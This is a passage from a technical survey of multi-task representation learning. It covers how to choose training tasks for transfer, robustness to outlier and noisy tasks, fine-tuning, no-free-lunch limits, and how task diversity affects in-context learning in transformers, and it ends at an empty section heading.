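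$$w_0^\top C_q^{-1}w_0,\qquad C_q=\sum_t q_t\,w_tw_t^\top ,$$

where $C_q$ is the task covariance with each head weighted by its share of the samples. For a known new task, the user chooses the shares that minimise this factor. For the worst new head of length one, the factor is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $C_q$, so the user maximises that eigenvalue.

Statisticians call the second choice an E-optimal design. *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) defines it as the set of experiments that minimises the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance matrix, and here $C_q^{-1}$ takes the place of that matrix. The unequal split in the earlier example with one rare feature was E-optimal.

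Knowing the new task can reduce the data needed, depending on which features the task uses. Suppose there are ten features, and each training head uses only one, with equally many heads for each feature. Sampling all training tasks equally then gives a factor of 10 for every new head of length one. If the new task uses a single feature, sampling only the training tasks with that feature lowers the factor to 1. If it uses all ten features equally, no division of samples among the training tasks gives a factor below 10.

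### An example with three training tasks

In an example with two features, three training tasks have heads $e_1=(1,0)$, $e_2=(0,1)$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, and the new task has the same head as the third. The least-squares combination, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, is $(0.354,\,0.354,\,0.5)$. Sampling in proportion to the squared coefficients takes 25% of the data from each of the first two tasks and 50% from the third. The sparse combination is $(0,0,1)$, so all the data comes from the third task.

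| Split of the samples | Shares (%) | Factor for the known new task | Factor for the worst new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 33, 33, 33 | 1.5 | 3 |
| squared least-squares coefficients | 25, 25, 50 | 1.33 | 4 |
| sparse combination | 0, 0, 100 | 1 | no bound |
| E-optimal | 50, 50, 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the known task, the sparse split needs a third fewer samples than the equal split. The E-optimal split assigns no data to the training task that is identical to the new task.

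The sparse split fails on a different task because its training labels depend only on the sum of the two features. A later task with head $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$ would lose almost all of its signal, and one with head $e_1$ would lose about half. This loss would not show up in the error on the original target task.

The same split also misses part of the signal when the user has misjudged the new head. If the true head is 10 degrees away from the third training head, about 3% of its signal lies in the unlearned direction, and more data on the third task will not recover it. Giving 5% of the samples to each of the other two tasks protects against this. It raises the factor for the known task only from 1 to 1.05, and the factor for the worst new task, which was unbounded, becomes 20.

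### Estimating the combination while collecting data

The user does not know the heads at the start and so cannot compute the coefficients. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022), in *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, estimate them in rounds:

1. Draw the same number of samples from every training task.
2. Fit the representation and the training heads jointly, then fit the new task's head on the frozen features.
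3. Compute the least-squares combination of the fitted training heads that gives the fitted new head.
4. Draw a larger batch, giving each task samples in proportion to its squared coefficient but never fewer than a set minimum. Return to step 2.

Without the minimum, a task whose coefficient was mistakenly estimated as zero might never get the data needed to correct the estimate. The minimum keeps the estimates of all large coefficients within a constant factor of their true values.

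For linear features, Chen, Du and Jamieson prove that an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of training samples of order

$$\frac{k(d+T)\,s\sum_t a_t^2}{\varepsilon},$$

plus an exploration cost that grows only as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Here $s$ is roughly the number of training tasks with coefficients large enough to matter. The bound for equal sampling has $T$ in place of $s$, so the saving is at most a factor of $T$.

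In their example of the full saving, $T-1$ training tasks use only the first $k-1$ features, while the last training task and the new task use only the remaining one. With $T=20$, $d=1000$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bounds are about 100,000 samples for the targeted split and two million for equal sampling. Both bounds are pessimistic, since the sharp rate of Cai and colleagues gives 200,000 for equal sampling, and ordinary regression on the last task alone would need about 10,000. The ratio is still 20, but the shared representation contributes nothing to this saving, because the new task is a copy of a training task. If the new task drew on five of the twenty training tasks, the saving would be at most fourfold.

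The proof's constants are too large to use in practice. In the running example with 20 evenly spread tasks, the minimum in step 4 would be hundreds of millions of samples per task. Chen, Du and Jamieson found that about 50 samples per round were enough in their experiments with linear features.

Those experiments used MNIST-C, which contains images of handwritten digits with 16 kinds of corruption. Each of the 160 tasks was to decide whether an image with one kind of corruption showed a particular digit. With 500 samples from the new task and 30,000 to 40,000 training samples, the linear version was on average 1.1 percentage points more accurate than equal sampling, and it did at least as well on 136 of the 160. With a small convolutional network and 200 new-task samples, the average gain was 0.68 points. These gains are larger than they look, because always answering "no" is right 90% of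 the time. However, each experiment ran only once per task.

The method usually drew most of its samples from tasks about the same digit as the new task. When the new task was the digit 2 with changed scale, it drew nearly all of them from tasks about the digit 5, and its error was higher than with equal sampling. Chen, Du and Jamieson attribute such failures mainly to the linear model, which does not fit these images exactly. The estimated coefficients can then be misleading, and using them to choose samples leads to higher error than sampling all tasks equally.

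### Drawing on fewer tasks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso*, show that it is better to split the data in proportion to the absolute values of the coefficients than to their squares. For a fixed combination, $\sum_t a_t^2/q_t$ is smallest when each share $q_t$ is proportional to $|a_t|$, and its minimum is $(\sum_t|a_t|)^2$. The best combination is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which needs at most $k$ training tasks.

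In the three-task example, the benefit comes entirely from changing the combination. Splitting the data in proportion to the absolute values of the least-squares coefficients would give shares of 29%, 29% and 41%, and a factor of 1.41, slightly worse than the 1.33 from splitting by their squares.

Wang and colleagues prove that for the worst new task, equal sampling and the squared rule can both need about $T/k^2$ times as many samples as the sparse rule, where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $k$ is the number of features. With ten features and 1,000 training tasks, that is a factor of ten. With ten features and only 20 training tasks, the result shows no advantage for the sparse rule.

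The procedure first samples equally from all tasks and estimates the sparse combination once, using the Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It then allocates the remaining samples according to this estimate. The number of samples the first stage needs does not depend on the accuracy the user wants.

On MNIST-C, the sparse rule was on average 0.54 points more accurate than the squared rule. For one new task, recognising the digit 1 in sheared images, the sparse rule reached 95% accuracy with about 33,000 training samples, including 15,000 used for exploration, while the squared rule needed about 61,000. Equal sampling had not reached 95% with 86,000 samples, but the differences in accuracy were modest. With 86,000 samples, the error was 4.3% for the sparse rule and 5.2% for equal sampling.

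Using few tasks matters most when each one takes a lot of work to set up. A robotics group may need weeks to build a test environment that then produces data quickly. Wang and colleagues simulated this by allowing data from only ten of the 150 training tasks after the exploration phase. A convolutional network was on average 2.2 points more accurate with the ten tasks the sparse rule chose than with ten picked at random.

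### Tasks with adjustable settings

Sometimes the user can create tasks instead of picking them from a list. For instance, a drone's flight depends on wind speed, which a wind tunnel can vary continuously. *Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes each task by a known vector $z$ of $p$ settings and assumes that the task's head is $Az$ for an unknown matrix $A$ with $k$ rows.

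Combining settings can produce a stronger signal than using any single one. Suppose there is one feature, the head is the sum of 80 settings, and the vector of settings $z$ has length at most 1. Raising one setting to 1 and leaving the rest at 0 gives a head of length 1. Raising all 80 to $1/\sqrt{80}$ gives a head of length $\sqrt{80}$, so the signal has 80 times the variance with the same noise. A method that treats the 80 settings as separate tasks can't use this combination.

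The algorithm first explores all $p$ settings coarsely to get a rough estimate of $A$. It then samples equally from $k$ combinations of settings that together cover the features. A user who wants full coverage can stop there, and needs only about $k$ tasks after the coarse exploration, rather than one for every setting. If the new tasks are known, a further stage concentrates on the settings that produce heads like theirs.

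For a single new task, the targeted version's bound is better by a factor of $k$. If the new tasks spread evenly over all the features and the settings affect some features much more weakly than others, the coverage version's bound is better by the same factor. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that the user does not know in advance whether the new tasks are evenly spread. These are upper bounds, so they do not establish which version would do better in practice.

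In simulations with 80 settings, four features and a linear representation, the targeted version reached the final error of equal sampling with 39% of the budget that equal sampling used, and the coverage version did so with 52%. With a neural network, the figures were 32% and 68%. But the new task had 8,000 samples. In the linear simulation it also had only 200 input dimensions, so regression could have learned it without transfer. With 800 samples and a neural network, choosing tasks did not help until late in training.

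Another experiment used recorded flights of two drones in different winds, and the method chose among 18 fixed tasks. For a new task with one of the drones, the method ranked other tasks with the same drone as the most relevant, and its error fell faster than with equal sampling.

### Choosing tasks before the features are known

All three methods are partly circular. They choose tasks by comparing heads, but a head has meaning only relative to a representation, and learning a representation requires data from suitable tasks. Each method therefore begins by sampling every task. The theorems also require a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix of training heads, so in effect the user must know something about the diversity of the tasks before collecting any data. For $T$ tasks, this singular value is $\sqrt{T\nu}$.

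If the first round misses a feature, later rounds may sample the wrong tasks. Suppose only one of 50 training tasks uses the tenth feature, and the first round collects too few samples from that task for the learner to find the feature. If the new task also uses the feature, its fitted head cannot reflect this, because the representation lacks the feature. With more training tasks than features, some combination of the fitted training heads will usually match the fitted new head exactly, even if a feature is missing. The method may then move samples away from the one training task that could reveal the missing feature. Requiring a minimum number of samples from every task eventually corrects this, but some of those samples go to irrelevant tasks.

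A more direct check is whether the new task's error on held-out samples is well above the noise. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* uses a similar test for tasks that arrive one after another. The learner first tries to fit each new task using its current features and a few samples, and retrains the representation only if this fails. A version of the eluder dimension for tasks bounds how often the learner can retrain.

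### Weights, data mixtures and robot demonstrations

If the data already exist, leaving tasks out may be unnecessary. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) proves that, for large samples, using all available training data is always optimal if each task has the right weight in the loss. The case for sparse selection is consistent with this result because it assumes that each sample takes money or effort to collect. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Method for Optimizing Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that when the weights cannot be adjusted, limiting the number of samples from each task can improve performance on the new task while using less data.

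Developers of large language models have a similar problem when they decide how much web text, code and other material to train on. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the ideal as a two-level problem of finding the mixture that gives the lowest evaluation loss after a model is fully trained on it. Solving this directly is usually impractical, so most methods approximate it.

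The available guarantees cover less than the transfer theorems do. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) proves that a mixture with the same composition as the target data is optimal if the training and target losses are the same within each kind of data, so the user must know the target's composition. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) guarantees that the optimiser converges, but this does not bound the error on a new task.

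Fitted formulas can lead to the same extreme choices as the sparse rule. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) predicts the loss on one benchmark from the mixture. The best mixture under its formula gives the most helpful kinds of data the largest weight allowed and the rest the minimum, so only that minimum protects other uses of the model. Fitting such formulas requires trial runs. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses optimal design to choose mixtures for these runs that help predict the loss accurately, rather than mixtures that cover the features.

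In robotics, the data that are hard to collect are often human demonstrations. Bagatella, Hübotter and colleagues (2024), in *Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies*, request demonstrations of the tasks that should reveal most about the expert's behaviour, and they prove performance guarantees under regularity assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) advises against taking a whole batch from the most uncertain task, because a few demonstrations may be enough to resolve the uncertainty if the task is simple. Its method picks tasks at random, with higher probabilities for the more uncertain ones. Both methods aim to improve performance on a given set of tasks, so neither shows that the set is diverse enough for learning to transfer to a task outside it.

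Spreading training samples over dissimilar tasks doesn't remove the need to know which tasks the model will be tested on. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) grouped the training tasks by similarity and sampled each group equally. Compared with sampling each task equally, this lowered performance on one test set, where it shifted training away from tasks like those in the test. It improved performance on another test set, where it shifted training towards such tasks.

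Another approach to coverage is to collect more data from whichever training task is doing worst. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) bounds the largest performance gap among the training tasks. In the linear setting above, such a bound would carry over to a new task only through the new task's coefficients $a_t$. If every training task has a root-mean-square error of at most $r$, the new task's error is at most $r\sum_t|a_t|$, not counting the error from fitting its head. This bound is large when the new task relies on a feature that the training tasks use only weakly, because the coefficients are then large.

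## When tasks share features only roughly or differ in their inputs

The rules for choosing tasks, like most of the bounds behind them, assume that every task uses exactly the same $k$ features. Large collections of tasks rarely do. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* cites a 2019 finding by Raghu and colleagues that pretraining on ImageNet helped little with medical images. Tasks can also differ in their inputs and label noise.

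### Similar features and outlier tasks

*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* gives each task its own $k$-dimensional feature subspace. These subspaces all lie within a subspace distance $h$ of a central subspace, so they are identical when $h=0$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the tasks may be outliers with arbitrary data, and the learner does not know which ones.

Suppose the learner finds the central subspace exactly and freezes it. With isotropic inputs and a head of length one, a task can still lose signal with a variance of up to $h^2$, and no amount of data reduces this loss. If there are no outliers, the best achievable excess risk on a training task is of order

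$$\min\Big(\frac{dk}{nT}+\frac{k}{n}+h^2,\ \ \frac{d}{n}\Big),$$

where $d/n$ is the error of regression on that task alone. The paper's spectral method achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if $n$ is at least of order $d$ and the heads are evenly spread. The $h^2$ term in its guarantee can be up to $k$ times larger if the tasks deviate from the central subspace much more in some directions than in others.

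In the running example, with 20 tasks of 5,000 samples each, sharing gives an error of about 0.1 and separate regression gives 0.2. Sharing therefore helps if $h^2$ is below about 0.1, which allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees between a task's subspace and the central one. Sharing features that match only roughly is most useful when each task has little data. With 50,000 samples per task, the limit on $h^2$ falls to 0.01, or about 6 degrees.

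The spectral method has four steps:

1. Fit each task separately by least squares.
2. Shorten unusually long weight vectors to a chosen quantile of all the lengths.
3. Take the top $k$ singular directions of these vectors as the shared features, and fit each task's head on them.
4. Refit each task on all $d$ inputs, with a penalty proportional to the distance between the new weight vector and the one from step 3.

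The last step lets the learner benefit from sharing without knowing $h$. The penalty is proportional to the distance from the shared fit rather than its square, so it pulls the refit towards the shared fit with a constant force of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the task's own data pull away less strongly than this, the refit stays exactly at the shared fit. Otherwise it moves to within order $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the separate regression, which keeps the excess risk at order $d/n$.

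Step 2 stops a single outlier with huge weights from determining the features, but many outliers of ordinary length can still distort them together. With ten evenly used features, each feature accounts for about a tenth of the total squared length of the heads. If a tenth of the tasks are outliers whose heads all point in the same false direction, they can displace a true feature. The guarantee therefore requires $\alpha$ to be below order $1/k$.

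Outliers also add a term $\alpha k$ to the bound. With ten features, one outlier among 20 tasks adds 0.5, so the bound is no better than the one for separate regression. The corresponding term in the paper's lower bound is $\alpha^2k^2/n$, or 0.00005, and it is not known whether any algorithm can get close to this lower bound. A penalised version of the joint fit tolerates outliers better when $n$ is large. It can beat separate regression if fewer than about $k^{-3/2}$ of the tasks are outliers, which is 3% for ten features, but it requires $T$ to be well above $k^2$.

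### Inputs that differ between tasks

In control problems, tasks with different predictors usually have different inputs too. Suppose each value in a sequence is $a$ times the previous value plus noise of variance one, and the task is to predict the next value from the current one. The long-run variance of the input is $1/(1-a^2)$, which is 1.3 for $a=0.5$ and 5.3 for $a=0.9$.

Such differences can bias methods that pool the tasks' means of $yx$, such as that of Niu and colleagues, because each mean is the task's weight vector multiplied by its input covariance. Suppose the tasks share one feature, the sum of two uncorrelated inputs, and all heads have the same magnitude. Both inputs have variance 1 in half of the tasks, but the second input has variance 4 in the other half. The means then point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,4)$. Their main direction is 73 degrees from the first axis instead of 45,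 and adding more tasks does not correct this error.

Standardising each task's inputs separately removes the bias but requires order $d$ samples per task. Fitting the features and heads jointly also avoids the bias, because the true predictor minimises each task's expected loss whatever the inputs are. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that with linear heads, the joint fit needs only about $k+P_\phi/T$ samples per task, where $P_\phi$ is roughly the number of parameters in the representation. For linear features in the running example, $P_\phi$ is 10,000, so the joint fit needs about 510 samples per task with 20 tasks and about 20 with 1,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes exact minimisation and that prediction errors are not concentrated on very rare inputs.

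The training inputs must still cover those of the new task. For nonlinear features, Zhang and colleagues state this condition in terms of the error that remains when the true features are predicted from a candidate representation by the best linear function. For any candidate representation, this error must be at least $c$ times as large in every direction on each training task's inputs as on the new task's inputs. For linear features, covariance dominance implies this condition. Under the condition, the earlier bound for linear features carries over, with the factor $w_0^\top C^{-1}w_0/c$. If the task covariance $C$ has zero eigenvalues, the inverse leaves out those directions, and the bound holds as long as $w_0$ is a combination of the training heads. Setting $k$ too high therefore does not invalidate the guarantee.

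Coverage can fail completely, with $c = 0$, even if all the heads are identical. For example, if every training X-ray shows an adult and the new task concerns infants, a network could compute the right features for adults and meaningless ones for infants and still have no training error.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate diversity for a particular representation. They fit a head for every task, then divide the average squared residual on the training tasks by that on the new task. The estimate converges to the right value if the labels contain no noise, but noise can make it badly misleading. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the excess risks are 0.01 and 0.10, the average squared residuals are 1.01 and 1.10. Their ratio is 0.92, while the true ratio is 0.1. Subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from both averages before dividing reduces this error.

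### Samples that depend on each other

Consecutive video frames or robot positions are far from independent. A common proof technique is to cut a recording into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and count each block as one sample. With blocks of 100 frames, 10,000 frames would count as only 100 samples.

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this loss if the influence of the past fades and the noise has mean zero given everything that came before. Dependence then raises the minimum number of samples the theorem requires, but above that minimum the error bound has the same order as for independent samples. The minimum for the training tasks grows by a factor of up to about 12 if dependence halves at every step, and up to about 380 if it falls by only 10% per step.

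They tested transfer by training networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart from camera images. The tasks differed in the masses of the cart and pole and in the length of the pole, and each training task had ten expert demonstrations. The expert controllers all located the same two points in the image but used them differently. With few demonstrations of a new task, networks with a frozen representation and a new last layer kept the pole up more often than networks trained on the new task alone. This advantage levelled off soon after the number of demonstrations of the new task passed ten. The theory predicts this limit, because its bound contains a term $k/n$ that more training tasks do not reduce.

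### Uneven noise

Like correlated inputs, noise that is stronger in some directions than others can tilt the estimated subspace. Duchi, Feldman and colleagues study this problem in *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022). According to *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, they prove a lower bound on the subspace error when all tasks share the same features.

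Suppose every task uses only the first of two inputs, with a mean squared weight of 0.1, and the fitted weights have an error variance of 0.05 on the first input and 0.5 on the second. The average squares of the fitted weights are then 0.15 and 0.5, so the main direction is the second input, which no task uses. Without knowing the noise, we cannot detect this mistake by adding tasks, because large true weights on the second input could produce the same averages. The split-half products of Niu and colleagues avoid the mistake because they average 0.1 and 0, which are the true mean squared weights.

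Some tasks may have noisier labels than others. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in half of the tasks and 9 in the other half, and both halves use the features in the same way. With equal weights, the error in the features is roughly proportional to the average noise variance, which is 5. Dividing each task's squared loss by its noise variance replaces this average with the harmonic mean, 1.8, which reduces the error as much as having 2.8 times the data would. $\nu$ needs the same scaling, which makes a feature that only the noisier tasks use count for a ninth as much.

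### Features that need adjusting for the new task

Freezing the features can fail even with unlimited training tasks and data. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) prove this in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* for tasks whose weight vector is $Bw_t+v_t$, where $v_t$ is specific to task $t$.

In their example, $k$ of the $d$ inputs have variance 1 and the rest have variance $k/d$. The shared features are $k$ directions among the weakly varying inputs, and they contribute a variance of 1/2 to the labels. Each task's own part depends on the strongly varying inputs and contributes a variance of 1. The joint fit has room for only $k$ features, so it learns the strongly varying inputs rather than the shared features because they explain more of the label variance.

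These features are of little use because a new task needs few samples to fit $k$ strongly varying inputs anyway. Knowing which of the other directions matter would save samples. Chua and colleagues prove that any method that starts from the wrong features has a worst-case excess risk of order $d/m$, the same as regression from scratch, even if the method then fine-tunes all the weights on the new task.

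The remedy is to allow for fine-tuning during training by fitting each training task with its own adjusted version of the representation and penalising the size of the adjustments. With $d=1000$ and $k=10$, the shared part of each weight vector has length about 7 and the task's own part has length 1, so the penalty is smaller when the representation captures the shared part and the adjustments capture the rest.

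With plentiful training data and 5,000 samples from the new task, the resulting bound is about 0.065, compared with 0.2 for regression from scratch. In simulations with two features and 1,000 training tasks, only the adjustable method learned the right subspace. Its error on the worst new task was also much lower than the frozen method's, and the gap grew as the number of inputs and the number of new-task samples increased together.

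Fine-tuning helps here because the task-specific parts lie among a few strongly varying inputs. If the inputs are instead isotropic and the task-specific part has length 0.1, freezing the correct shared features adds at most 0.01 to the error. The fine-tuning bound for 5,000 samples contains a term of $0.1\times\sqrt{1000/5000}$, or about 0.045, so it shows no advantage over freezing. The method also has to be tuned to how similar the tasks are, as *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* points out.

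### What no algorithm can do without knowing which tasks are close

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2022), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Multitask Learning*, proved that no algorithm can always work out from the data which tasks to rely on, even when all tasks have the same best yes-or-no classifier. As Hanneke and Xu describe the result, a few good tasks are hidden among many noisy ones. A learner given the tasks' ranking by relevance can use all the samples from the good tasks. But for any learner given only the samples, there is some version of the problem where its error is of the same order as if it had learned from the new task's own $m$ samples alone.

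The good tasks always have the correct label at the one input that matters. A noisy task may by chance have the same wrong label in all $n$ of its samples, which makes it look just like a good task. If the number of noisy tasks is exponential in $n$, this happens often enough to hide which label is correct. The proof works only for $n<2/\beta-1$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the labels are less noisy. At $\beta=0.5$, that allows at most two samples per task.

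Hanneke and Xu removed this limit by making the good tasks noisy as well. For any $n$ and any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a problem with $T \ge n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ tasks. Ignoring constants, a learner that knows which tasks are good has error at most $(n\,t)^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, where $t$ is the number of good tasks. No learner without that knowledge can do better than order $(n\sqrt T)^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and ten samples per task, the construction needs ten billion tasks, of which about 4.6 million are good, and not knowing which ones are good makes the error at least 13 times as large.

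The theorem shows that no single algorithm given only the samples can match the informed learner's best rate on every such problem. The hard problem changes with $n$, so the theorem does not imply that a fixed set of tasks stays hard as its data grow. It also does not imply that transfer must do worse than learning alone.

If the number of tasks $T$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, the obstacle largely disappears, and pooling all the data is nearly optimal in this setting. It is unknown whether the obstacle remains for numbers of tasks between this and exponential.

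Pooling is not always the best choice, however. Suppose one task has informative labels and all the others have coin flips for labels. If $T$ is at least of order $n$, the error from pooling does not shrink as $n$ grows. For each task, Hanneke and Xu instead keep every classifier that fits the task's data nearly as well as the best one, then choose a classifier that was kept for every task. The coin-flip tasks rule out almost no classifiers, so the choice depends almost entirely on the informative task, and the error falls as $1/n$.

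The diversity theorems avoid the impossibility result by assuming that all tasks share the same features and that the training tasks' heads cover the new task's head. Samples alone may not show whether these assumptions hold, so it still helps to know where the tasks came from.

### Finding the broken assumption

The checks in the table follow from the arguments above, but nobody has validated them as a set. Each one uses the earlier test of leaving out one training task. The number of samples from that task should stay below the break-even point, because above it, learning the task alone can work better even if every assumption holds. A high error on just one omitted task may also mean that the task needs a feature no other task uses.

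| Assumption | Symptom in held-out tasks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks use the same features | On most tasks, the error with frozen features levels off above the noise, however many training samples there are | Refit each task with a penalty on its distance from the shared fit |
| No task is an outlier | Removing one training task lowers the error on most of the others | Shorten long weight vectors, or drop the task |
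| Training inputs cover the new ones | The error is concentrated on inputs that are rare in the training tasks | Collect such inputs |
| Input distributions are the same | Features from pooled averages do worse than features from the joint fit | Use the joint fit, or standardise each task if $n$ is well above $d$ |
| Samples are independent | The error is much higher on new recordings than on unused parts of old ones | Hold out whole recordings and collect more of them |
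| Noise is even | Residuals differ widely between tasks, and giving noisy tasks less weight lowers the error | Divide each loss by its noise variance; multiply estimates from split halves |
| A new head is enough | Fine-tuning all the weights beats a new head on frozen features | Allow small adjustments for each task during training |
| The training tasks are relevant | Adding more tasks raises the error | Rank tasks using outside knowledge, and compare with learning alone |

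## Whether task diversity predicts transfer in trained neural networks

Most of the theorems so far assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss and that a new head is then fitted on frozen features. In real networks, gradient descent may not reach that minimum, and language models often handle a new task from examples in their input, without any refitting. Experiments on such networks have produced mixed results on whether diversity predicts transfer, partly because researchers use "diversity" to mean different things.

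### Gradient steps and the spread of the heads

Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022) prove in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* that both MAML and ANIL can recover the true feature subspace by gradient steps when the features are linear. ANIL is a variant of MAML that adapts only the head to each task.

At every step, ANIL draws a batch of tasks, takes one gradient step on each task's head, and then updates the shared representation. In the simplest version, with unlimited samples, this update multiplies the part of the learned matrix outside the true subspace by

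$$I-\beta\Psi,\qquad \Psi=\text{average of }\hat w\hat w^\top\text{ over the adapted heads},$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. The error therefore shrinks fastest in the directions that the heads use most, and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi$ limits the overall speed. If the adapted heads are close to the true ones, that eigenvalue is proportional to the diversity level $\nu$. The guaranteed rate for ANIL falls with the cube of the condition number of the task covariance. By that guarantee, the earlier nine-to-one split of heads would take about 729 times as many steps as an even split, although the real slowdown may be much smaller.

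If all tasks share one head, $\Psi$ has rank one and each step can correct only one direction. Training with a shared head failed to find the subspace in the simulations. It is a weaker method than the two-stage procedure's joint fit, which gives each task its own head.

MAML also adapts the representation to each task, which weakens the effect of varied heads. In one simulation with $d=20$ and $k=3$, nearly all the heads' weight lay along one direction, with expected eigenvalues of 301, 1 and 1. MAML converged quickly only when its starting subspace was already fairly close to the true one. A version without second derivatives failed even from such a start, but it succeeded when the heads were centred on zero.

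*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a small nonlinear network. Each yes-or-no label depends only on the signs of $k$ features. The diversity condition is that two inputs with different sign patterns get the same label on exactly half of all possible tasks. Random parity tasks, in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of features in a chosen subset are negative, satisfy this condition.

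The training takes one gradient step on each task's head and then one on the shared layer. The second step pulls together inputs that tend to have the same label across tasks. Under the diversity condition, two inputs have the same label more often than chance only if all $k$ signs match, so the shared layer keeps the $k$ relevant directions and suppresses the rest. For $d=1000$ and $k=3$, the theorem requires about 190,000 tasks and 64 million samples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms.

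The parity of a random subset of three features leaves out at least one of them with probability 7/8, and no number of samples from that task can reveal the missing feature. The parity of all three depends on every feature, but gradient methods need at least order $d^k$ samples to learn it, which is a billion here. A set of tasks can therefore depend on every feature and still be a poor training set for gradient descent.

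In a simulation with $d=32$ and $k=3$, the learned features became more accurate as the number of tasks rose, even though the total number of samples stayed the same. There are only eight parities of three features, so tasks beyond the eighth repeat labelling rules already seen and mainly even out how often each rule appears. The separate guarantee for new tasks is much weaker because it requires $d$ to be exponential in about $k^5$.

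### Learning a task from examples in the input

During in-context learning, a trained transformer reads several pairs $(x,y)$ from a new task and predicts the label of the next input, while its weights stay fixed. The network has to fit the head internally, using a procedure it learned in training.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether that procedure works on new tasks. Each task was a linear regression with eight inputs, and the transformer received up to 16 examples at a time. They measured diversity as the number $T$ of distinct weight vectors in the training data, and drew these vectors at random from a Gaussian.

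They compared the network with two ideal methods. The first predicts with a weighted average of the training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well. It minimises the training loss. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal when each task's weight vector is drawn afresh from the Gaussian.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. Yet 64 random vectors would be ample diversity for a refitted linear head, because they cover eight dimensions well. The smallest eigenvalue of their task covariance is about 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfectly even spread. A refitted head can use any linear combination of the training vectors, whereas a weighted average cannot leave the region between them.

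As the number of training tasks $T$ grew, the network's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. More samples from the same tasks made the network rely more on its training tasks when $T$ was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but improved its predictions on new tasks when $T$ was above it. By contrast, in the theorems for refitted heads, increasing $n$ with the tasks fixed never makes the bound worse.

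The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks, so $\nu$ and $k$ alone don't determine how many tasks are required. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was only about 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it, while more layers or wider embeddings raised it. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the small transformer first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so stopping training early would have kept it closer to that general method.

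Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the span condition much more directly in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They drew new weight vectors throughout training so that the network could not memorise a list, but they took all of them from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional input space. They then tested the network on two kinds of new task.

The first kind lay between the two subspaces, inside their combined ten-dimensional span but in a region where training had zero probability. The second kind was tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$. For a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention, and in the limit of long inputs, they prove that the risk is

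$$\sigma^2\ \text{ inside the span},\qquad q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2\ \text{ outside it},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $q$ is the dimension of the span. The signal has variance $q$, so a 30-degree tilt loses a quarter of it. This is the same loss that a frozen linear representation suffers when part of the new task's weight vector lies outside the learned subspace.

In that limit, the simplified model's training depends on the weight vectors only through their covariance, so its success inside the span is largely built in. Training is the same for two separate subspaces as for a single ten-dimensional one with the same covariance. A six-layer GPT-2 transformer does not have this restriction, but its errors followed the same pattern. The pattern also held for curves. After training on multiples of three basis functions, one function at a time, GPT-2 could predict mixtures of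 the three. When it was trained on one basis function, its error grew as the new curve moved further from that function.

Lying in the span of the training vectors is still not enough for transfer in general. Kwon and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Goddard and colleagues in which the training vectors came from part of a sphere and the network generalised further as that part grew. Any patch of a sphere, however small, contains a basis of the whole space, so the span condition held throughout. But vectors from a small patch are nearly parallel and give a small $\nu$, so the result fits a graded measure of diversity.

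Task mixtures can also shorten training. Transformers often spend a long time on a plateau before they begin to learn in context, and Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that mixing several kinds of regression shortens it. Kwon and colleagues explain this in their simplified model for two task groups whose subspaces overlap. The network learns the shared directions first because they appear in both groups, then quickly learns the others. Using an approximation to the training dynamics, they estimate that this shortens the main part of the plateau by at most about 17%. The comparison data came from one group with the same overall span, so this result concerns training speed, not which new tasks the network can eventually do.

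### What extra tasks do to internal features

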